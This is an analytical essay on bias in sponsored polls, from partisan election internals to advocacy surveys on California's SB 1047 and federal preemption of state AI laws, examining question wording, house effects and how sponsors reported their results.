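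The most detailed comparison with actual results is a separate HuffPost analysis of 136 internal polls from House and Senate races in the last 50 days of the 2010 campaign. The polls overstated the sponsor's side by an average of 4.5 points, and 70% erred in its favor. The 60 Democratic polls overstated their own candidates by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 1.5 points for the 76 Republican polls.

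It would be easy to conclude that Republican pollsters were more honest that year. However, comparing polls with results mixes the sponsor's lean with any error that all the polls shared. Suppose sponsors in both parties added the same lean, s, and that all polls in these races overstated Democrats by x. Then:

Democratic polls: s + x = 8.3
Republican polls: s − x = 1.5

The solution is s = 4.9 and x = 3.4. On this reading, both parties' polls leaned toward their sponsors by about 5 points, and the shared error offset most of the Republican lean. The Senate polls make this more convincing because the same calculation gives a sponsor lean of about 5 points there too, even though the pattern reversed, with Republican polls off by 6.0 points and Democratic ones by 3.9. The House polls give 5.4. The estimate is rough, since the parties mostly polled different seats and some districts may have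 swung late.

Cook and his fellow analyst Stuart Rothenberg have defended campaign polls, arguing that campaigns hire better firms and spend more on getting the sample right. The 2010 data give them some support. Polls by two Republican firms, OnMessage and Public Opinion Strategies, showed no discernible lean. Public Opinion Strategies also polled Nevada that September for a trade group, the Retail Association of Nevada, and found the Democratic senator Harry Reid ahead by five points, a result that looked like an outlier at the time but proved very accurate. So a sponsored poll isn't necessarily slanted, and it helps to know the polling firm's record as well as who the sponsor is.

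Silver used to subtract 6 points from the sponsor's lead. In 2024 he estimated from polls in his own database that published internal polls lean about 3 points toward their candidate in presidential races, and somewhat more in races for Congress and lower offices. He doesn't specify whether he means support or the lead, but his other examples are all leads. Together, the studies suggest a typical sponsor effect of roughly 3 to 6 points on the lead, or 1.5 to 3 points on support.

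Individual polls can be off by much more. In June 2014, House Majority Leader Eric Cantor's campaign published a poll that had him 34 points ahead in his primary, which he lost by about 11. An independent poll for the Daily Caller also had him ahead, by 11. Primaries are hard to poll because the results depend so much on guessing who will vote.

The figures from election polls are best treated as a minimum for issue polls, because sponsors of issue polls have more freedom and less accountability. Everyone who polls a Senate race asks nearly the same question, and the election reveals any large error. The sponsor of an AI poll can write its own question, and no vote later tests the poll's accuracy.

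### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 campaign produced an unusual number of sponsored polls, most of them Democratic. Wyhof-Rudnick (2026), in *Why does every poll seem to show a tossup now?*, counted House polls back to 2006. By mid-September, Democratic-aligned pollsters accounted for 56% of House polls that year, up from an average of 24% over the previous four cycles. 77% of those Democratic polls showed the race within five points, the highest share on record, even though the seats ranged from safely Democratic to overwhelmingly Republican. Wyhof-Rudnick attributes part of the surge to a good year for Democrats and part to campaigns using close polls to raise money.

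Sponsors don't always want to show the biggest lead they can find. Donors rarely give to a candidate who is 20 points behind or 20 points ahead, so a candidate in a hopeless district wants to look competitive. Advocacy groups have similar reasons to choose numbers that suit their audience. A group that opposes a bill might emphasize the bill's popularity to alarm its members, but its weaknesses when addressing legislators.

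Nearly 80% of the internal polls published by late October came from Democrats. Smith (2026), in *Is the Polling Wrong?*, thinks this is simply because they had good news. The election results support this explanation. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five national pollsters' final surveys with the outcomes of six toss-up Senate races, all of which Democrats won. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. The average miss ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson.

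The comparison doesn't estimate a sponsor effect for 2026 because it left out House races, partly because campaigns sponsor so much of the polling there. But it shows that many polls from one side can reflect a real advantage as well as spin. The same could be true when most of the polls on an AI bill come from its supporters.

Republican-affiliated pollsters dominated the polling in some Senate races. A week before the election, *Will Republican Pollsters Try to Skew the Final Averages?* (Scher, 2026) found that they had not skewed the averages.

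Sponsored polls did worse in the summer primaries. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, polls from Abdul El-Sayed's side gave him double-digit leads, and he won by one point. Several late independent polls had agreed with his, so sponsorship doesn't fully explain the error. One pollster who had worked for a group supporting El-Sayed said afterward that his turnout model had underestimated older, poorer and rural voters. In a Hawaii congressional primary with no independent polling, someone leaked two internal polls from the challenger Jarrett Keohokalole's campaign. The first had him eight points behind and the second had him seven ahead. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi raised his implied chance of winning to 70%, but he lost by 21 points.

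### How polling averages correct for house effects

A polling average can include sponsored polls if it first adjusts for each pollster's house effect. The basic model is:

poll result = true lead + house effect + sampling error

Suppose a firm's last ten polls showed margins that were, on average, 4 points better for its clients than those in other polls of the same races. Sampling errors mostly cancel over ten polls, so the firm's estimated house effect is about +4. When its next poll has a client ahead by 6 points, the polling average counts it as a 2-point lead.

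More elaborate models separate the sources of error. One election forecasting model in *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) has terms for the pollster, the interview method (telephone or internet), the sample (registered or likely voters), the state, and periods when one party's supporters are less willing to answer polls.

In October 2024, Silver applied his adjustment to a batch of internal polls from Donald Trump's campaign. The adjusted numbers almost exactly matched the public averages in each state. He took this as a sign that the lean of published internal polls is highly predictable. That inference is partly circular, because the size of his adjustment depended on how far the Trump polls were from the public ones.

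A deeper problem with estimating house effects from other polls is that the comparison shows only how far pollsters lean relative to one another. If every firm leaned 2 points further toward Democrats and the true Democratic lead were 2 points smaller, the polls would show the same results. Forecasters therefore need an outside assumption. They can assume that house effects average out to zero, or compare each firm's past polls with election results.

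*How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) used past results to estimate the lean of about 480 polling organizations, then shifted each new poll by its firm's lean. This greatly improved its forecasts of the 2018, 2020 and 2022 Senate elections. The method needs a track record for each firm. In *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), which compared presidential polls with results, the average pollster had 41 polls, but 15% of polls came from firms with too few to estimate a house effect.

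Neither method removes an error that all pollsters share. The Washington Post calculated that polls had overestimated one party or the other by an average of two points across 14 election cycles, according to Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026). In 2020, they overestimated Democrats by 4.7 points. Assuming that house effects average zero leaves such an error in place. Using past errors to correct for it works only if the error recurs in the same direction, and in the 2026 Senate toss-ups the large misses went the other way.

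### Why the correction fails for issue polls

The first obstacle to measuring a sponsor effect in AI policy polls is that no vote follows, so they can only be compared with other polls. That comparison requires polls that asked about the same thing. Advocates' AI polls usually each have their own wording, so a gap between two of them could come from the polling firm, the sponsor or the question.

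Assuming that the leans average zero is also much riskier for polls on a bill than for election polls. Suppose true support for a bill is 50%. Three groups that favor the bill publish polls showing 60%, and one opponent publishes a poll showing 40%. The average is 55%. Under the zero-average assumption, the supporters' polls lean 5 points too high and the opponent's leans 15 points too low, so the "corrected" estimate is still 55%, which favors the side that published more polls. In a close election, both parties usually have the money and the motive to answer each other's polls. They did in Illinois, where dropping the two partisan polls narrowed Kirk's average lead only from about 2 points to about 1. On an obscure bill, there is no guarantee that both sides will publish polls.

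Ballot measures, in states that allow them, are the closest thing to a test of policy polls because voters decide directly on a proposed law. A pollster who asks the question in the official ballot language can compare the answers with the result. The comparison is imperfect because the campaign may change minds before the vote, many adults don't vote, and the official wording can itself help one side. But over enough measures, it could show whether sponsored polls lean toward their sponsors and by how much. SB 1047 never went to California's voters, and there is no national ballot for federal preemption, so polls on either can't be checked this way.

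### Telling respondents who is paying

A sponsor could also affect the answers if respondents know who is paying and adjust what they say. The experiment closest to an advocate's issue poll is reported in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (2009), by Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues. They recruited 3,000 people from two opt-in online panels and asked them, among other things, about gun control and their opinion of various organizations. A month later, they invited the same people to a second survey without mentioning any connection to the first. The invitation named one of three made-up sponsors, chosen at random: the National Coalition of Gun Owners, the National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence, or the neutral-sounding National Center for the Study of Crime.

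The sponsor made almost no difference to who took part. Between 66% and 68% of each group completed the second survey, and those who did were similar across the groups. Answers changed a little among people who already liked the gun owners' group. The researchers counted how many of each person's answers had moved in a pro-gun direction since the first survey. When the gun owners' group appeared to be the sponsor, the quarter of respondents who liked it least averaged 1.11 such changes, and the quarter who liked it most averaged 1.50. The researchers suggest that respondents were trying to help a sponsor they sympathized with.

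The effect on the overall result was much smaller than those two figures imply. Across all four quarters, respondents made an average of about 1.34 pro-gun changes for the gun owners' group and 1.33 for the neutral center. Supporters shifted toward the sponsor and detractors shifted away, so the shifts nearly canceled. The average for the victims' group was about 1.24, less than a tenth of an answer per person below the neutral center.

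In *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) ran three experiments that varied whether a political survey identified a partisan sponsor, and one also varied which sponsor it was. They expected dramatic effects but found only minor ones in all three.

Academic sponsors don't seem to affect surveys much either. *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?* (2019) compared surveys under the name of a university and of a marketing firm, and found no evidence that the sponsor affected the quality of responses. In *Reaching Across the Political Aisle*, researchers placed otherwise identical Facebook advertisements for a survey under the names of New York University and the University of Mississippi. They expected political sympathies to influence who responded, but found no significant effect on response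 rates or attitudes. Universities are a weak test of how advocates affect polls as sponsors, since few people think of a university as having a side on a bill.

These results probably apply well to AI polls that use online panels. Tourangeau and Groves's respondents got their invitations from the panel company, as panel members normally do, and half of those in one panel received at least 1.5 survey requests a week. Such people may barely notice who the sponsor is. Someone who gets a telephone call or a letter from an advocacy group might notice the sponsor more.

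Polling firms often don't name the client to respondents, so respondents can't react directly to the sponsor. But the survey's description can still affect their answers. In the gun experiment, the researchers told some people that the second survey was about crime prevention and others that it was about gun control. The first group expressed slightly more support for gun control, by about 0.07 standard deviations, which would be roughly 3.5 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

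An earlier experiment by Galesic and Tourangeau changed a survey's title and apparent sponsor together. Respondents answered the same questions about incidents at work in either a "Sexual Harassment Survey" from a feminist organization or a "Work Atmosphere Study" from a neutral institute. Those who got the harassment version rated the incidents, including relatively innocuous ones, as more bothersome and more likely to count as harassment. Many questions about AI are at least as open to interpretation. For example, respondents deciding whether a chatbot's behavior is "harmful" may well judge it more harshly in a survey titled "Children and AI Safety" than in one titled "Technology and the Economy," even if they don't know who paid for the survey.

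## Six polls on one California bill

Advocates seldom poll on exactly the same AI proposal, so their results are hard to compare. California's SB 1047 is an exception. Between May and September 2024, advocates ran six polls of the state's voters on the bill, and support ranged from 28% to 77%.

The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to write and follow safety plans, test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, and be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, a different bill on advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

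| Sponsor | Polling firm | Interviews (2024) | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely voters, phone and online | 77% | – |
| AIPI | None (own poll) | July 9 | 1,000 voters, online | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | None (own poll) | August 4–5 | 1,000 voters, online | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters, online | 28% | 46% |
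| AIPI | None (own poll) | Released late August | Statewide | 70% | – |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill | None (own poll) | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters, online | 62% | 25% |

The May poll's summary gives no opposition figure, and The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, reported only the support figure from AIPI's late August poll.

AIPI and the Chamber both polled people online in early August, within about a week of each other, and their support figures were 37 points apart, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

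AIPI's own polls found 59%, 65% and 70% support, but the first increase, from July to early August, is weak evidence of growing support. Opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, as the undecided share fell from 22% to about 10%. Among people who took a side, support fell from 75% to 72%. Each poll had a margin of error of about ±5 points, so chance could also explain the six-point rise in overall support.

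The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, publicized AIPI's July results in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the data confirmed that the opponents' campaign had little impact. No earlier poll had used the same wording, so the July results couldn't show whether the campaign had changed opinion.

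### What respondents read

In May, a David Binder Research poll described a proposal under which California companies would test their most powerful new AI systems before release. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as "shutting down the power grid" or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the state's attorney general. The question included no costs or arguments against the proposal.

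The 77% therefore mostly measures support for the principle. Support rose to 82% after the firm told respondents more about the core provisions. This poll probably had the best sample of the six, because the firm chose people from voting records and interviewed them in English and Spanish by phone, text and email.

AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), gave respondents arguments from both sides. It first described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions." Respondents then read that supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents feared the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest.

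That is most of the business case against the bill. But AIPI also told respondents that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering," which made the opponents sound dismissive of the dangers respondents had just read about. AIPI's late August poll began with the same description of the bill.

The Chamber told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats." It added that, according to "some," burdensome regulations like this could drive investment and jobs out of California. The question did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm, and it included no arguments from the bill's supporters.

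The preceding question also helped the Chamber. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the pollster's memo on the results, shows that respondents had just read an estimate from unnamed experts that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The state had roughly 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been an increase of about 60%. The pollster then asked how important it was for California to lead in AI, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. In AIPI's July poll, the question on the bill came first.

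The memo's summary also claims that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 could hamper innovation and hurt jobs. None of the five questions listed in the memo asks whether voters have that concern. The idea that the bill could have these effects came from the Chamber's description of it.

AIPI let people answer "not sure," while the Chamber offered "neutral," which 26% chose. These answers aren't equivalent, because "neutral" combines people who see merit on both sides with people who don't know. The Chamber's poll offered "don't know / not sure" on other questions but not on this one. Uncertain people could still choose "neutral," and that option can't explain the Chamber's result, since only 38% of those who took a side supported the bill.

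### The questions against the bill's text

When the Chamber polled, the current version of the bill was dated July 3. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have created a Board of Frontier Models and, under it, a Frontier Model Division, both within an existing state agency.

Calling this a new agency was fair, and a later California Assembly committee analysis also described the board as "a new state agency." But the claim that it would determine how companies could develop AI models was exaggerated, because developers would have written their own safety plans. The division's tasks would have included reviewing developers' annual compliance reports, charging fees and updating the thresholds for which models the law covered.

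The Chamber's least defensible phrase was "small startup companies," because the bill's main rule covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. A 2024 California Assembly committee analysis cited the cost threshold in arguing that the bill's requirements were "not onerous." The American Prospect reported that the threshold was higher than the estimated cost of any known model.

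The July text might eventually have covered smaller companies because of one gap. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. That much computing would cost about $30 million at the price implied by the main threshold, but computing gets cheaper. The final version added a $10 million minimum.

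The phrase "tens of millions of dollars" was roughly accurate about the size of the fines. The version the California Legislature passed in late August set the maximum at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. But these penalties applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, not whenever a developer ignored "orders from state bureaucrats." The attorney general also had to sue to collect them.

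The Chamber could have asked a question that was both accurate and critical of the bill. The July text required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. It also required annual outside audits from 2028 and barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Voters might reasonably object to any of these provisions.

AIPI's description was accurate but incomplete. It mentioned liability only for catastrophic harm, whereas the July text set civil penalties for violating its rules more generally. AIPI knew this mattered, as it reported in early August that only 17% of voters agreed with a proposal by Anthropic to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards beforehand. Someone who read AIPI's description could easily have thought that the bill already worked much as Anthropic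 proposed.

AIPI also left the Frontier Model Division out of the bill summary in its main question. When it asked about eight provisions separately in July, the division had the least support, with 53% in favor and 34% unsure, while 74% supported requiring safety measures.

The May question had a smaller error. It referred to "California companies," but the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state.

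The bill also changed between polls. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty on August 15, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal news service. The Chamber's interviews had ended three days earlier, and the Chamber was promoting the results about two weeks after the change.

### The dispute over the Chamber's poll

The Chamber got its figures into Politico's California newsletter just before the Assembly's final vote on August 28, which went 48 to 16 for the bill (CalChamber, 2024). It didn't publish the full results at first, so for several hours the public had the percentages without the question. Garrison Lovely obtained the results and quoted the question in The American Prospect, and the Chamber quietly published them later that day.

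Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, said the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the financial penalties. That is a fair defense of the penalty amounts, but not of the phrases "small startup companies" or "state bureaucrats." The bill's findings mention startups, but as a group that should have access to AI innovation and computing power.

Wiener replied that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring" and called it a push poll. Bold Decision interviewed about 1,000 people and reported their answers, so it wasn't a push poll in the strict sense. His complaint about the description was mostly justified, though "made-up" was slightly exaggerated, since the question was right about the new agency and roughly right about the fines. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called the question "really badly biased" and said AIPI's was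 much fairer.

Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, a group that co-sponsored the bill, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst." She also found it telling that such leading questions had not produced majority opposition. This argument is weak, because a quarter of respondents chose "neutral," and the slanted question drew 62% opposition among those who took a side.

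### The poll AIPI wrote with a critic

Earlier polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had critics as well. AIPI acknowledged the criticism without repeating it, and responded with a jointly written poll. AIPI's founder, Daniel Colson, developed the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI.

Their main question described more of the bill than any earlier question had, including audits, certification of compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also put the opponents' case first, reversing the order AIPI had used in July, and dropped the phrase "fear mongering". In the new wording, opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and that open-source AI was essential to competition and safety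 research. Supporters again cited cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The wording still wasn't perfectly neutral. It included the bill's official title, which begins with "Safe and Secure Innovation." It also left out the size of the fines and the risk of companies leaving the state, so the main question did not test the Chamber's case. Ball's objections to the bill differed from the Chamber's.

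Voters supported the bill by 62% to 25%, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favor. The 37-point lead was close to the 40-point lead in AIPI's early August poll, even though an opponent had now helped write the question.

The joint wording seems to have mattered more when Colson and Ball asked which side's arguments voters agreed with. Voters agreed with supporters' arguments by 54% to 28%, a 26-point lead. AIPI's early August poll had found a 54-point lead on a similar question, 70% to 16%, but its version of the opponents' case again included an accusation of fear mongering. In the joint wording, opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that AI laws should focus on current harms, and that long-term risks were a national matter. The better-written arguments may not account for the whole change, because the polls were six weeks apart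 and one sampled voters while the other sampled likely voters.

The lead shrank again, to 48% against 33%, when the poll named people and organizations on each side. Supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Critics included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many AI startups and investors. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill, but only 50% sided with its supporters on this question. Republican support dropped less, from 53% to 47%, possibly because Pelosi and Breed are prominent Democrats. But the question also gave each side's arguments, this time including "burdensome regulations" and harm to smaller companies, so the poll can't separate the effect of the names from that of the arguments.

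The joint poll and the Chamber's poll also had different headline results on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only federal regulation. These results are compatible because a voter can prefer a federal law but want a state law if there isn't a federal one.

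### Two more polls, one of them independent

Another poll came from the bill's backers while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a YouGov poll of 1,136 registered voters across the country, reused the May description almost word for word. It found that 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure.

YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without a "not sure" option, and 80% chose "sign it." The forced choice raised support by only two points and opposition by eight. Economic Security Project Action put the 80% in its headline and quoted Olle in the release. The organization had less excuse than most for asking a one-sided question, since Olle had attacked the Chamber for doing so less than a month earlier.

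The most useful check is USC's *State poll* (2024), which reports a survey of 1,685 likely California voters that the University of Southern California ran with two state universities from September 12 to 25. It found 56.9% support for the bill and 14.7% opposition, with about 28% on neither side. The release describes the bill only as requiring developers of advanced AI to adopt safety measures and doesn't print the question, so a favorable description may have raised support here too. But the universities weren't campaigning for the bill, and their support figure is close to AIPI's 59% in July and the joint poll's 62%.

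### What the results can support

The polls are fairly strong evidence that voters supported the bill's purpose. Every poll that presented SB 1047 as a safety law found majority support, including the universities' poll and the one that Ball helped to write. The Chamber's result shows only that voters turn against the bill when all they hear about is bureaucrats, fines and lost jobs. That is useful to a campaign planning its advertisements, and the Chamber could have presented it honestly as a message test.

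The polls can't show what share of Californians actually supported SB 1047. They also can't show which phrase affected the answers most, because no sponsor published a split ballot. The 37-point gap between the AIPI and Chamber polls in early August could come from the invented details, the omission of the bill's safety purpose, the jobs estimate given before the question, the "neutral" option or differences between the samples. Most likely, several of these contributed.

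Few voters probably had an opinion on the bill before pollsters described it. The Chamber found that 87% of respondents had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but it didn't ask whether they had heard of SB 1047. AIPI didn't ask either in its 15 questions in July.

In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their state legislators to vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. And 34% weren't sure whether Newsom should sign it. Respondents answered these questions after considering eight provisions and the arguments on both sides, so they knew far more about the bill than most voters did. Asked how a legislator's support for the bill would affect their own vote, 47% said it would make no difference.

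Yet when AIPI asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, it offered no "not sure" option. Nearly everyone answered, and 60% chose "just right." Many of these people had just been unable to decide whether the bill should pass, so they can hardly have had a firm view on whether it was strict enough, and "just right" is the easy choice for someone who is guessing.

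## Federal or state rules: opposite headlines from the same polling firm

The SB 1047 polls concerned a single bill, but the preemption proposals kept changing. Two sponsors of preemption polls hired the same polling firm less than a month apart and announced opposite results.

### From a ten-year ban to a narrower bill

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate then softened the provision so that states could still regulate AI but would lose federal money for broadband and AI if they did, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). That summer, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

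Supporters of preemption argue that state overregulation could slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents reply that Congress has written no rules of its own, so blocking state laws would leave nothing in their place. One of the institute's examples is a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users.

In November 2025, Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. The White House also drafted an executive order and then reportedly shelved it (Tech Brew, *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025). President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). TechNet and Demand Progress both polled that month. Congress left preemption out of the final defense bill, and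 on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that the effort could fail for lack of consensus. In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

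Their next bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as introduced on July 23, is narrower. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors.

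As of September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will take control of the House in January. As of the start of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding the states.

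### The two Morning Consult polls

Morning Consult interviewed 1,978 registered voters for TechNet on November 22–24, 2025. Asked to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies," they chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. TechNet's topline lists no "don't know" option. When asked again near the end of the survey, they chose the national policy by 75% to 25%, which is the result TechNet announced.

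Morning Consult then interviewed 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project on December 17–19. Respondents first read that Trump had recently signed an executive order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws" on AI. They could answer that states should have the ability to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns," that states should be prohibited from doing so "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations," or that they weren't sure. Letting states pass laws was the choice of 57%, while 24% chose prohibiting them and 18% weren't sure.

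Among respondents who chose a side, the December poll favored state laws 70% to 30%, nearly the reverse of TechNet's first result. On that basis, the states' side did 41 points better in the December poll than in TechNet's.

Differences between the samples can't explain much of that. The same firm polled the same type of voter online both times, and Trump voters made up 44% of each sample. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 3 points, or 4 with a realistic allowance for weighting.

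The executive order, which Trump signed between the two polls, is a more serious possibility. It could have turned people against preemption by making it real or by attaching his name to it, but polls had already produced both results before he signed it. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), from June, voters had also chosen a single national policy by 71% to 29%. Other sponsors kept finding more opposition than support for blocking state laws, including Demand Progress, which polled with the firm Tavern Research in the same week as TechNet's November poll.

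| Sponsor | Polling firm | Dates (2025) | Interviews | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Echelon Insights | Released May 29 | 1,022 | A ten-year block on state AI rules, in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| TechNet | Morning Consult | June 3–4 | 2,065 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71–29 for national, later 76–24 |
| Institute for Family Studies | YouGov | June 18 | 763 | A ten-year block on state AI rules | 55% opposed, 18% in favor, 27% not sure |
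| TechNet | Morning Consult | November 22–24 | 1,978 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71–29 for national, later 75–25 |
| Demand Progress | Tavern Research | November 24–25 | 2,257 | Whether states may make their own AI laws | 52% yes, 35% no, 12% not sure |
| Tech Oversight Project | Morning Consult | December 17–19 | 1,800 | Whether states may pass AI laws | 57% yes, 24% no, 18% not sure |

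Differences between the questions explain nearly all of the gap. Voters gave TechNet the same answer before and after the summer's fight in Congress, and they gave the other sponsors broadly consistent answers all year. The order might have added a few points to the Tech Oversight Project's result, but opposition to blocking states was already above 50%.

### What each question left out

TechNet did not ask about stopping states from passing laws. Respondents could choose a national policy because they wanted the federal government to act on AI, without wanting states to do less. The phrase "development policy" was also ambiguous, since it could mean rules for AI developers or a plan to promote the industry. The only alternative offered was 50 sets of mandates, which few people would prefer to one.

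The Tech Oversight Project's question didn't mention a federal law, so respondents who thought states should step aside once Congress had acted couldn't express that view. The reasons given for the two options were also uneven. The reason for letting states pass laws was that it would serve "local needs and concerns," while the reason for prohibiting them was that it would spare companies a patchwork of state laws. A fairer version would also have given a public benefit for the prohibition, such as giving people in every state the same protections.

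Its introduction was also imprecise. Trump's order relied on lawsuits and funding, but the phrase "restricts states from enacting their own laws" makes it sound more like a ban. The introduction also named the president, and 53% of TechNet's respondents disapproved of him.

Demand Progress's poll gives a rough idea of how a political cue like this can affect people. When the question named no party, 57% of Democrats said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 30% said they should not. After being told that Trump and some Republicans were the main people proposing to block state laws, 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose the bill and 14% said they should support it. The two questions differ in other ways, so the cue may not account for the whole change. In a sample of all voters, the same cue might also push Trump's supporters toward his position, which would cancel part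 of the effect. The Tech Oversight Project's topline doesn't break its result down by party, so there's no way to check whether this happened.

Both sponsors also began with questions that helped their case. Before the Tech Oversight Project asked about state laws, its respondents had judged seven possible effects of AI, five of them harmful, given their opinions of Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and considered whether a White House dinner for technology leaders gave companies undue influence. Before TechNet's respondents made their first choice, they had considered whether China might be winning the AI race and whether a single national standard would keep the United States competitive.

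TechNet then gave each respondent 12 more items before repeating the choice. Nearly all of these items favored a national standard, with statements about startups, national security and China. One sentence presented the case for the states, in which "others" said that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. The items raised support for a national policy by only 4 points, about as much as the similar questionnaire did in June.

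This could count in TechNet's favor, since its headline result hardly depended on the arguments. But many respondents may have repeated their earlier answer, even though TechNet reminded them that people sometimes change their minds during a survey.

The November questionnaire does appear to include a split ballot. About half of the sample was asked whether "individual states" shouldn't control how AI products are developed for everyone else, and 64% agreed while 17% disagreed. For the rest, the statement referred to "large states like California or Texas," and 60% agreed while 23% disagreed. TechNet may have expected that naming two big states, one liberal and one conservative, would increase agreement, but agreement was four points lower. TechNet deserves credit for publishing both versions.

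### How the sponsors reported their results

TechNet announced in a press release that 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. But the statement in the poll was that these authorities "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to spot security weaknesses and "should not set national security standards" for AI.

Dropping the word "national" greatly changes the meaning. Few people think a city council should set national security standards, whatever their views on AI. "Security standards" alone could include a state rule on how chatbot companies protect customers' data, which many of the same people might support.

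The item also joined two claims. A respondent might agree that state officials lack expertise but think they should set standards anyway with outside help. The claim about expertise is itself hard to reject, because the statement was only that officials "may not" have it. In June, TechNet reported the same item as 69% agreeing that state and local governments "do not have" the capacity to identify vulnerabilities that state regulation of AI could create. This changed "may not" to "do not," left out the claim about who should set standards, and added a suggestion that state regulation creates security problems. Joining the claims let TechNet announce one in June and the other in November.

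In the subheading of its November release, TechNet also claimed that Americans overwhelmingly want Congress to take the lead on AI, rather than "individual states or other entities." The poll question listed Congress, the president and "someone else" as choices, but not the states. Congress got 49%, a clear lead but not an overwhelming one, and 21% had no opinion. Only 17% chose the president, an awkward result for supporters of the executive order that Trump signed 17 days after the interviews ended.

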